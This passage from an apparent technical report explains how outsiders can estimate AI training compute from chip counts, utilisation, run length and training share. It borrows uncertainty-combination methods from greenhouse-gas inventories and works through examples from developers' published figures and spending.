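The third row shows the most likely mistake. The hardware-based formula uses the peak for the format the developer trained in, which here is mostly 8-bit. But typical utilisation figures come largely from 16-bit runs, and DeepSeek measured its own utilisation against the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for training with 4-bit numbers. It describes the result as a measure of effective training speed, not of how fully the 4-bit circuits were used. With a 4-bit peak four times the 16-bit peak, the wrong combination would put the estimate off by a factor of four.

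An outsider using a default utilisation should therefore usually pair it with the 16-bit peak, even if the developer trained in 8-bit. Under this convention, a very efficient 4-bit run could eventually have a utilisation above 100%, because it could perform more operations per second than the chip's 16-bit peak.

Taking a chip's peak speed from its data sheet can introduce another factor-of-two error. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That figure assumes "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. For ordinary training the peak is half as high, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* explains.

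When a chip runs several jobs at once in different formats and its logs can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, but argue that a regulator concerned with risk should prefer to err on that side.

The advice doubles the estimate for a run like DeepSeek's with a utilisation of 35%. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. If one of the jobs used 4-bit numbers, a model trained with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP could appear to exceed it. These errors may be tolerable for deciding which companies to question first, but they would distort a world total because they all go in the same direction and can't cancel out.

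Sometimes the number format is unknown. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's matrix-multiplication units, and Epoch AI thinks these unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four.

A publisher of default values could avoid most of these mistakes by giving the conversion factor as a single number for each chip. DeepSeek-V3's factor of 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per H800-hour is correct whichever peak the reader assumes. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a factor of 1.6 × 10^18 for the H100, which is 30% higher.

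### Carbon dioxide, methane and utilisation

Default emission factors are most reliable for CO2 from fuel, which depends almost entirely on the fuel's carbon content. For gas oil, Ezcurra gives a default of 74.1 kg per GJ and a range of 72.6 to 74.8, so the error is about 2% at most. Methane comes from fuel that didn't burn completely, so the amount depends on the burner and its maintenance. Nitrous oxide depends on conditions such as flame temperature. In Ezcurra's sample inventory for teaching, the emission factors for burning fuel have an uncertainty of 5% for CO2, 25% for methane and 50% for nitrous oxide.

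Of the two parts of the conversion factor, peak speed is like the carbon content of a fuel, because it depends only on the chip and the chip's maker publishes it. Utilisation is more like an emission factor for methane or nitrous oxide, because it depends on the equipment and how people run it. Utilisation in the published language-model runs varies even more than Ezcurra's 50%, with the highest value three times the lowest.

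Inaccurate emission factors for methane and nitrous oxide from burning fuel have little effect on an inventory's total because the amounts are small. In Ezcurra's sample, power stations and other energy industries emit about 96 million tonnes of CO2, and nitrous oxide with the same warming effect as 0.33 million tonnes of CO2. A 50% error in the nitrous oxide figure would change the combined total by less than 0.2%. An error in utilisation, however, causes an equal percentage error in the estimate of training compute.

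Utilisation is more predictable than methane from a badly maintained boiler because chips are so expensive that developers gain a lot by using them well. Raising utilisation from 20% to 30% adds as much training compute as buying 50% more chips. Very low utilisation is therefore less likely in a long, costly run than in a small experiment.

### Default values and how they age

A single default for all AI training would be indefensible, as the recommendation model shows. Defaults for particular kinds of work are more reasonable. The published values support something like this:

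| Work | Default utilisation (16-bit peak) | Evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training one large language model | 35% | Published runs from 18% to 57% | Factor of 2 |
| All training jobs at one company | 20% | Averages for Nvidia (20%) and xAI (11%) | At least a factor of 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | None | No published values | Unknown |
| Recommendation models | None | One published value of 1.4% | Unknown |

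The 35% default is within a factor of two of the figure for every language-model run listed earlier. That is accurate enough to show that a model estimated at 10^26 FLOP exceeds the European threshold, but not accurate enough to show this for a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A default works better for a total than for a single run, since high and low values partly cancel out. Ezcurra makes the same distinction for forests, where the average carbon stock of a country is much better known than the stock of any one site. Suppose a sample of 22 runs had an average utilisation of 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (both figures are invented). The 95% range would be about 20 points either side of 35% for one further run, but only about 4 points either side for the average. The narrower range is valid only if the sample is representative, and a sample of runs that developers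 chose to publicise would still be biased if it were larger.

There is little data for setting a better default. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Utilisation among these rose by a factor of 1.1 per year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2. At that rate, a default of 35% would need to rise to 56% after five years. Beam's 18% on much newer chips doesn't fit the trend, but one run isn't enough to disprove it.

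Peak speeds change faster. Epoch AI found that the chips used for the largest models became about 1.4 times faster each year, so a conversion factor for an "average chip" would be about half the true value after two years. A table with a separate row for each type of chip avoids this problem, since an H100's peak speed stays the same. But the table would need more upkeep than the IPCC's default for gas oil, which has hardly needed updating since 2006. The table's publisher would have to add rows for each generation of hardware, and new utilisation values whenever developers adopted a different number format or spent more of their time on reinforcement learning.

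## Estimating run length and the share of time spent training

Multiplying the number of chips by the conversion factor gives the operations a cluster performs per hour, so the estimator still needs the number of hours. For a single model, that is the length of the training run. For a developer's annual total, the estimator needs to know what share of the year's 8,760 hours the chips spent on training.

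### How long training runs last

The main phase of DeepSeek-V3's training processed 14.8 trillion tokens at 272.8 billion a day, so it took 54 days, slightly less than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for recent runs. An estimator who knew nothing about a run could assume 2.8 months. If the true length were between two and four months, that assumption would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.4, whereas the default for utilisation can be wrong by a factor of two.

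But a default run length needs regular updating. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest models grew by a factor of about 1.5 per year, with an 80% range of 1.4 to 1.7. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.7 per year and chip speed by a factor of 1.4, so longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year. At that rate, a default would be about half the true length after two years.

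This growth probably can't continue for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs should last less than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms and still finish with a better model. Suppose the technology improves at a steady rate *g* per year, and a developer must finish by a fixed date. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date, with the technology of the time, so what it achieves is proportional to:

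L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips improve by a third each year and nothing else changes, *g* is about 0.28 and the best length is 3.6 years. A limit of 14 to 15 months corresponds to chips and algorithms that together become about 2.3 times better each year. At that pace, a developer with two years to spare could start now and get 24 months of training with today's technology. If the developer waited ten months, each remaining month would accomplish twice as much, so the last 14 months would equal 28 months with today's technology.

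If budgets are growing, developers who wait can also buy more chips, which shortens the best run length. Epoch AI has put the limit at about nine months and projected that the longest runs would reach it around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036.

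The argument depends on some doubtful assumptions. New chips arrive every year or two, not continuously, so a three-month delay often gains nothing. A developer can also use its chips for something else after the run, so buying them early costs less than the formula implies. Past runs don't suggest that developers make this trade-off either. Among 95 runs up to 2023 with known lengths, the average run used a type of chip that was already two and a half years old. The longest run lasted six months, though, so the argument's conclusion may still be right. Competition gives developers a simpler reason to keep runs short. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is why OpenAI didn't spend more time and compute on training GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

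An estimator who knows only the size of a cluster can use a one-year limit on run length to set an upper bound on training compute. But that bound is three to six times the compute of a run that lasted two to four months, so the estimator can use it to rule out a very large model but not to determine how large the model was.

### Working out the length from dates

Developers rarely publish the start and end dates of a run. Outsiders can look for the date a suitable cluster opened, which is the earliest the run could have started there, and the model's release date, which is the latest it could have ended.

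OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI linked the model to a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, whose size it estimated partly from satellite images. Its 80% range for the length of training is 90 to 165 days. Most of that range could come from not knowing the exact start and end days, since 31 May to 1 September is 93 days and 1 May to 30 September is 152.

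If the estimator had assumed that training continued from the start of May until GPT-4.5's release, the estimated run length would have been about ten months, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range, because developers spend time testing and adjusting a model before they release it. When Epoch AI matches models to a year's spending, it allows about one quarter for this delay. For GPT-4.5, that allowance would put the end of training in late November, two months after the date Epoch AI considers likely.

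Even so, the number of chips was less certain than the length of the run. Epoch AI's range for the cluster is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.8 for the length. GPT-4.5 also trained on more than one cluster, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI. In such cases, the run may not have started when a given site opened, and that site has only some of the chips used.

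Clusters often open in stages, so multiplying the final number of chips by the length of the run can overstate the chip-hours. If a developer starts a run on 50,000 chips and doubles the number halfway through, the average is 75,000, and using the final 100,000 would overstate the chip-hours by a third.

### When a run has no clear end

Pre-training has a fairly clear beginning and end, but post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, may not. Developers now repeat post-training to produce new versions of the same model, and Erben and colleagues say OpenAI's frequent updates make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one.

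OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was probably the starting point for several later models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1-preview to an early version of o3, added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the models they came from. For the other updates to GPT-4o, such as the version that generates images, the range was 1% to 100%. Including every update could more than double an estimate that covers only the training done before the first release.

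Post-training may also use a different number of chips, so the estimator shouldn't multiply one chip count by the total run length. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, then post-trains it on 10,000 chips for 60 days (invented figures). The two phases use 4.5 million and 0.6 million chip-days, for a total of 5.1 million. Multiplying 50,000 chips by all 150 days would give 7.5 million, which is 47% too high.

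The opposite error is also possible. Beam's reinforcement learning lasted only four weeks but may have used more than three times as many chip-hours as its pre-training. It is safer to estimate chips and hours separately for each phase and to state which version of the model the total covers.

### What else the chips do

Estimating a developer's total training compute for a year requires the share of chip time spent training, but not the length of each run. Chips that a developer owns or rents may be training a model, running experiments, generating synthetic data, answering users' questions (inference) or standing idle. A data centre looks much the same from outside in each case.

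For some companies, even the number of chips available to the AI laboratory is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI tries to exclude core business uses, such as recommending advertisements, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says some of DeepMind's own work may support them.

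Most evidence on the training share comes from spending, because companies and journalists publish budgets more often than usage logs. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. It rented almost all of its chips, so its cloud bills covered nearly all the computing power it used. Epoch AI collected three figures from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. It then added this to the training figure to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes research from training.

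By this estimate, R&D took 74% of OpenAI's spending on computing. The accounting assumption makes little difference, since the share would be 77% if OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years and 69% if it hadn't spread them at all. It matters more that the estimate leaves out the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products. Epoch AI thinks that the chips used for this may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding a quarter to the 2024 total would lower the R&D share to 59%. The investor documents also date from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last part of the year.

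### Final training runs and everything else

R&D spending includes much more than the training of released models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each of OpenAI's final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours and by a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. For the other models, it started from an estimate of training compute and calculated the cost of renting enough chips to supply it. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, which was a tenth of the R&D spending and 7% of all OpenAI's spending on computing.

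Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The table combines their results with figures from Epoch AI and other Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025:

| Developer and period | Spending on computing | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D |
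|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | Not applicable | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | Not applicable | 12.3% |

The three percentages for final runs are similar, even though OpenAI spent over 20 times as much as either of the others. But they are less certain than they look. About 40% of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D spending on computing. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's total omits the cost of hardware that the company owns, so its true percentage may be lower.

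Using these percentages can also be circular, because Denain and Wu calculated the cost of most final runs from estimates of their training compute. An outsider who multiplied MiniMax's R&D spending by 22.6% to find its training compute would mostly recover Denain and Wu's original estimates. The percentages can serve as rough defaults for other developers, but they provide no new evidence about these three.

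A share of spending can differ from a share of operations because a developer pays for rented chips whether they run or not. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than final runs do. Suppose final runs take 10% of the chip-hours at 35% utilisation, and other R&D takes 90% at 15% (the utilisation figures are invented). The final runs then perform 21% of the operations, so multiplying all the R&D operations by 10% would give about half the correct figure for the final runs.

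The split also changes quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Using the 2024 figure of 74% for 2025 would have overstated R&D by nearly half. The share that goes to final runs may have changed as well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5.

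### What Anthropic's filing shows

Publicly traded developers have to publish accounts, which could replace some of these press reports. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November put the nine-month total at $18.8 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

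These figures improve the estimate of Anthropic's total spending but not of its training share. Sacra points out that the expense is a single line covering more than serving customers, and neither account of the filing breaks it down. The table's figures for 2025 come from earlier press reports. Epoch AI used a reported $4.1 billion for training models as Anthropic's R&D spending. It calculated the cost of inference from the company's revenue of $4.5 billion and its gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers. Those costs were therefore 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

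Even total spending on computing power is hard to convert into chip-hours, because prices change. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to buying $5 billion of short-term computing power at higher prices. If prices rise by 25%, the same spending buys 20% fewer chip-hours.

### Subtracting inference from the total

An obvious shortcut is to estimate the cost of inference from revenue, subtract it from the total, and treat the rest as R&D. For Anthropic's first nine months of 2026, revenue was $33.2 billion and the computing expense $18.8 billion. If computing is the only direct cost of serving customers, the result depends on the assumed gross margin:

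| Assumed gross margin | Cost of inference | Left for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (as in 2025) | $19.9 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 50% | $16.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 60% | $13.3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 70% | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

Using the previous year's margin gives an impossible answer, and raising the margin from 50% to 70% quadruples the amount left for R&D. Outsiders would struggle to estimate the margin accurately enough, since even the companies get it wrong. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46% for 2025 but achieved 33%. An estimate that relied on the forecast would have understated the cost of serving customers by about 19%.

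The problem is a general one, and inventory compilers have a formula for it. If two estimates, *A* and *B*, have independent percentage uncertainties *a* and *b*, then:

uncertainty of (A − B) = √((a × A)² + (b × B)²) ÷ (A − B)

Subtracting *B* makes the denominator smaller but not the numerator, which combines the two errors in absolute terms. In an example from Ezcurra, one source emits 500 tonnes, give or take 30%, and the compiler subtracts 400 tonnes, give or take 20%. The errors are 150 and 80 tonnes, which combine to 170. The difference is 100 tonnes, so its uncertainty is 170%, and the range runs from −70 to 270 tonnes. If the compiler subtracts 100 tonnes instead of 400, with the same 20% uncertainty, the result is 400 tonnes, give or take 38%.

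Subtraction therefore works best when training uses most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of about ±27%. Suppose an outsider also estimates the number used for inference to within 30%. If inference uses half the chips, subtraction leaves 870,000, ±62%. If inference uses 80%, subtraction leaves 350,000, ±180% or so.

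Estimating the R&D share directly is more accurate because an error in the total number of chips then changes the chips assigned to inference and to R&D in the same proportion. If the share is 50%, give or take 10 percentage points, its relative uncertainty is 20%, and multiplying it by the number of chips gives a result uncertain by 34%. The result still becomes less reliable as the share shrinks. With the same 10 points of uncertainty, a 20% share would make it uncertain by 57%.

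Neither calculation isolates training. The remainder after subtracting inference includes experiments, synthetic data generation and idle chips, so separating out the final training runs would require another uncertain estimate.

### Comparison with fuel statistics

An inventory compiler can calculate a country's total CO2 emissions from diesel without knowing what the fuel was used for, because nearly all fuel sold is burned and a tonne of diesel releases the same CO2 whether it moves a lorry or heats a school. Dividing the diesel between lorries and tractors can be difficult, but a mistake only moves emissions from one category to another. A chip-hour, however, counts towards training compute only if the chip was training a model, so a mistake about what the chip was doing changes the total.

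Fuel records are also unusually good. Ezcurra explains that price incentives and tax rules encourage accurate accounts, and he estimates the remaining error from later corrections to the statistics. In his example, a ministry revised its figure for one year's gas oil by 4.5% and another year's gasoline by 3.7%, so he puts the uncertainty at about 5%. Cloud companies' bills may be just as accurate, but they don't have to show what the customer used the computing time for.

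The available evidence leaves out most of the chips that a world total must include. The five developers in Epoch AI's study used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's working supply. If they used 45% of it and devoted 58% of their chip time to R&D, and everyone else devoted between 10% and 50%, the world average would be between 32% and 54%. The 10% and 50% figures are guesses.

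### Is the training share the weakest input?

Estimating the compute for a single model doesn't require the share of time spent training if the cluster and dates are known. The estimated run length may be wrong by a factor of about 1.4, but utilisation is a greater problem, particularly during reinforcement learning.

If training includes all of a developer's R&D, its share can be estimated more reliably than utilisation. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic range from about 50% to 74%, so a default of 60% would be wrong by a factor of no more than about 1.2. But these estimates cover only two companies, and a developer with few customers could spend a much larger share on R&D.

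For the final training runs of released models, the training share is probably the weakest input. If final runs take 10% to 23% of R&D chip time, and R&D takes 50% to 74% of the total, final runs take between 5% and 17% of a developer's chip time. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 9%, with an error of nearly a factor of two, and it is based on three companies whose figures themselves depend on estimates of training compute. Utilisation has a similar error, but its estimate is based on many more runs, and the high cost of chips discourages developers from letting utilisation fall very low. No comparable pressure keeps the training share steady, because a company can move thousands of chips from training to serving customers whenever demand rises.

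## Combining the uncertainties

A hardware-based estimate multiplies several numbers, each of which may be wrong. If all of them are too high, the result is far too high, but usually some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Inventory compilers have two standard procedures for calculating the remaining uncertainty. Both produce a 95% range, which should contain the true value 19 times out of 20.

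A hypothetical example shows how the procedures apply to training compute. An outsider wants to estimate how much compute a developer used to train a model on its cluster of 100,000 H100s. The outsider's best guesses are that training lasted 90 days (7.78 million seconds), that the model took 70% of the chip time, and that utilisation was 40%.

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds × 0.70 = 2.15 × 10^26 FLOP

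The peak speed comes from Nvidia's data sheet, so the outsider treats it as exact. The chip count is uncertain by 30%, the utilisation by 40%, and the duration and training share by 50% each.

### Adding errors in quadrature

The procedure that the IPCC calls Approach 1 squares the percentage uncertainty of each input, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is known as adding in quadrature:

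uncertainty of a product = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

In Ezcurra's gas oil example, the amount of fuel is uncertain by 10% and the emission factor by 2%. The emissions are uncertain by √(10² + 2²), or 10.2%, so a perfect emission factor would hardly improve the result. A compiler who starts from the fuel's volume needs four inputs, with uncertainties of 5%, 5%, 4% and 2%. These combine to about 8%, about half their sum.

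The rule works because small fractional errors in the inputs to a product roughly add. If one input is too high by a fraction *a* and another by a fraction *b*, the product is too high by *a* + *b* + *ab*. For errors of 5% and 4%, *ab* is only 0.2%, and Approach 1 omits it, which leaves *a* + *b*. When the errors are independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their sum equals the sum of their variances, which gives the formula.

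For the invented cluster:

√(30² + 40² + 50² + 50²) = 87%

The range runs from 0.29 × 10^26 to 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its lower end is implausibly low, at 13% of the central estimate. That is close to the result if all four inputs were at the bottom of their ranges at once (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11% of the central estimate), which independent errors would almost never produce.

Approach 1 fails here because the combined error is too large. Ezcurra lists its assumptions: the errors are independent, symmetric and normally distributed (a bell curve), and their standard deviations are no more than about 30% of the mean. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations each way, so an uncertainty of 50% means a standard deviation of about 26%. Each input is therefore within the limit, but the result has a standard deviation of 44%, which exceeds it. Kuenen, Dore and Pulles (2019), in *Uncertainties*,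 a chapter of the European guidebook for air pollution inventories, give the same limit but accept Approach 1's rule as an approximation above it.

The approximation fails for larger errors. One more input with an uncertainty of 100% would raise the total to 132%, and the range would then include negative amounts of computation. Emissions inventories have this problem too, since the IPCC's range for nitrous oxide from burning fuel extends from a tenth of the default factor to ten times it. *Uncertainties in the Emissions Database for Global Atmospheric Research (EDGAR) emission inventory* (Solazzo, Crippa and colleagues, 2021) describes how EDGAR, a European Commission database of the world's emissions, handles it. EDGAR first applies an IPCC correction to uncertainties above 100%, which would turn 132% into about 150%. It then replaces the bell curve with a skewed one that can't go below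 zero.

### Using factors instead of percentages

For large uncertainties, Ezcurra also uses factors. An estimate of 100 with an uncertainty of a factor of 2 has a range of 50 to 200. Factors suit training compute because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the quadrature rule no longer needs the errors to be small. Suppose the outsider's uncertainties are factors of 1.3 for the chips, 1.4 for utilisation, and 1.5 each for duration and training share:

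√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 0.715

The overall factor is e^0.715, or 2.0, and the range is 1.05 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Part of the change at the lower end comes from the inputs, because a factor of 1.5 gives a range of 67% to 150% of the estimate, while ±50% gives 50% to 150%. To separate this effect from the effect of the method, the outsider can use a variant of Approach 1 that Ezcurra offers for lopsided errors, which combines the downward errors separately from the upward ones.

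| Method | Uncertainty of the inputs | 95% range (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | ±30%, 40%, 50%, 50% | 0.29 to 4.0 |
| Approach 1, with downward and upward errors separate | Factors of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.87 to 4.0 |
| Quadrature on a logarithmic scale | Factors of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.05 to 4.4 |

The last two rows use the same inputs, but only one of their ranges includes 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues proposed raising the European threshold to that level. The logarithmic version is better for a product of positive numbers.

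### Monte Carlo simulation

Approach 2 replaces the formula with repeated trials. The estimator describes each input with a probability distribution, and a computer picks a random value from each and multiplies them. One trial might combine 112,000 chips, 35% utilisation, 118 days and a training share of 81%, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The next might combine 95,000 chips, 44%, 66 days and 60%, for 1.4 × 10^26. After thousands of trials, the computer sorts the results and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, leaving the 95% range.

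If every input has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the simulation gives the same factor of 2.0 as the formula. The simulation becomes useful when an input doesn't fit that distribution. For example, the training share can't exceed 100%, but a factor of 1.5 above 70% is 105%. With a log-normal distribution, about 4% of the trials would use a share above 100%, so the estimator should choose a distribution capped at 100%.

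Ezcurra recommends a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely, when the compiler knows only the ends of the range. A triangular distribution suits cases where an expert can judge the most likely value, and a log-normal one suits quantities that result from multiplication. He warns that several distributions may fit the same data well but differ radically at the extremes, where there are few observations. Because the extremes determine the 95% range, the compiler should consider how the quantity arises as well as how well the curve fits.

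The number format is the most awkward input in the invented case. If the source for the 40% utilisation doesn't specify the format, the matching peak speed could be twice as high (8-bit) or half as high (32-bit). Treating this as another independent factor-of-2 uncertainty raises the overall factor from 2.0 to 2.7 and widens the range to between 0.80 × 10^26 and 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

That calculation assumes the peak could be anywhere between the two extremes, but there are only a few formats. Suppose the outsider can rule out 32-bit and thinks there is a 30% chance that the figure refers to the 8-bit peak. In a simulation, 30% of the trials would then use double the peak speed, and the range would be about 1.1 × 10^26 to 7.1 × 10^26. The lower end is now above 10^26 because the remaining doubt can only raise the estimate.

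Epoch AI runs 10,000 trials for its estimates of chip components and for some of its chip counts. More trials make the ends of the range steadier, but they can't correct a badly chosen input. The shape of an input's distribution sometimes matters little. When Epoch AI switched its price assumptions for Google's and AMD's chips to log-normal distributions, its central estimates and ranges barely changed.

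### Which input to improve

Dividing each input's squared logarithm by the total gives its share of the variance, which shows where better data would help most:

| Input | Uncertainty | Share of variance, format known | Share of variance, format unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factor of 1.3 | 13% | 7% |
| Utilisation | Factor of 1.4 | 22% | 11% |
| Duration | Factor of 1.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Training share | Factor of 1.5 | 32% | 17% |
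| Number format | Factor of 2 | None | 48% |

If the format is unknown, an exact count of the chips would reduce the overall factor only from 2.7 to 2.6. Learning the format would reduce it to 2.0, and a single sentence from the developer could be enough to reveal the format.

A ranking like this depends heavily on the input ranges. If the outsider knew the format but had only a default utilisation, uncertain by a factor of 2, utilisation would account for 55% of the variance and the overall uncertainty would be a factor of 2.6.

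Wang and colleagues published a ranking of this kind for the emissions from training AI models. They attributed about 66% of the variance to the estimate of training compute, 27% to the hardware and the data centre's efficiency, and 7% to the electricity supply. But they assumed an uncertainty of 30% for compute and 20% for hardware. The ratio of the squares of those numbers is 2.25, close to the 2.4 in their simulation, so the result mostly reflects their assumptions. Their conclusion that compute matters most therefore depends on how good the evidence is for the 30% and the 20%.

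### Errors that move together

All the calculations so far assume that the errors are independent. They might not be if the outsider took every input from the same source. A company trying to impress investors might exaggerate its chip count, its utilisation and the length of the run all at once. If the four errors always move together, nothing cancels and the factors simply multiply:

1.3 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.1

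The range would be 0.53 × 10^26 to 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, even with the number format known.

Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together exactly. A coefficient of 0.5 between every pair of inputs would give an overall factor of 3.1. There is rarely enough evidence to calculate the coefficient, so Ezcurra suggests trying the extreme cases to see how much the answer changes.

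Correlation has little effect on the combined range when one error is much larger than the other. To estimate the price of Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI started from its range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and added a premium of 10% to 20%. It assumed no correlation and got $38,000 to $49,000. With full correlation, the range would have been about $36,000 to $50,000.

Errors can also offset each other. In Ezcurra's example, a compiler multiplies tonnes of fuel by the energy per tonne and then by the CO2 per unit of energy. The last factor is the fuel's carbon content divided by the energy per tonne, so an energy figure that is too high makes this factor too low by the same proportion. Treating the two errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty.

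Peak speed and utilisation have the same relationship, as DeepSeek-V3's two possible peak speeds showed. Ezcurra advises defining the inputs to be as independent as possible, which here means using a single figure for operations per chip-hour. Similarly, if a cloud company's bill gives the total chip-hours, the outsider should use that total instead of separate estimates of chips and days.

The opposite problem arises when one uncertain number enters the parameter-based formula twice. Suppose an outsider doesn't know the number of training tokens and assumes 20 per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, or 120 times the square of the parameter count. If the parameter count is too high by a factor of 1.5, the result is too high by a factor of 2.25. An analyst who entered parameters and tokens as independent inputs would miss this.

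### Adding up many developers

A national or world total is a sum, which has a smaller percentage uncertainty than a product of the same numbers would. Approach 1 again combines the errors in quadrature, but in tonnes or FLOP rather than percentages. Ezcurra adds five sources of between 100 and 800 tonnes, with uncertainties of 10% to 80%, and gets a total of 1,900 tonnes with an uncertainty of only 13%. The source with the 80% uncertainty contributes a tenth of the variance because it is the smallest.

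Real inventories show the same pattern. For 30 European countries in 2023, *Compilation of uncertainty estimates reported in national greenhouse gas inventories* (Hercule, 2025) gives an uncertainty of 46% for land use and forestry, 31% for waste and 19% for agriculture, but only 5% for the total. The main reason is that most emissions come from burning fuel, which has an uncertainty of just 3%. Errors in different sectors also partly cancel. If the errors in all six sectors had gone in the same direction, the uncertainty of the total would have been about 10%.

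Errors don't cancel if they have a common cause. Suppose an estimator applies a default utilisation of 35% to every developer, using the invented sample of 22 runs described earlier. One developer's true utilisation could differ from the default by 56% either way, and the default itself is uncertain by 12%. For *N* developers of equal size, the uncertainty of the total is:

√(56² ÷ N + 12²)

The combined uncertainty is 57% for one developer, 16% for 25 and 13% for 100. It can't fall below 12% however many developers are included, because the same default is used for all of them and any error in it doesn't average out.

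The largest developers also limit how much the individual differences can cancel. If five of them each had 16% of the world's training compute, their differences from the default would leave the world total uncertain by 20%, no matter how many small developers shared the rest.

EDGAR applies this reasoning to countries. Solazzo and colleagues assume that if two countries use the same IPCC default factor for a source, their errors are fully correlated and add directly. They don't make this assumption for countries with their own factors. Full correlation gives the widest possible range, and they chose it partly because they saw no better way to estimate the true coefficient. Hercule follows the EU's own inventory, which assigns each pair of countries a coefficient of 0, 0.5 or 1.

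Assuming that uncertainties are correlated can widen the combined range considerably. For three related sources of nitrous oxide from British farmland and manure, Solazzo and colleagues calculated a range of −74% to +305% with full correlation and −59% to +259% without it.

Replacing a default utilisation with a developer's own figure therefore reduces the error for that developer and stops that error from being correlated with other developers' errors. This is another reason to use Tier 2 for the largest developers.

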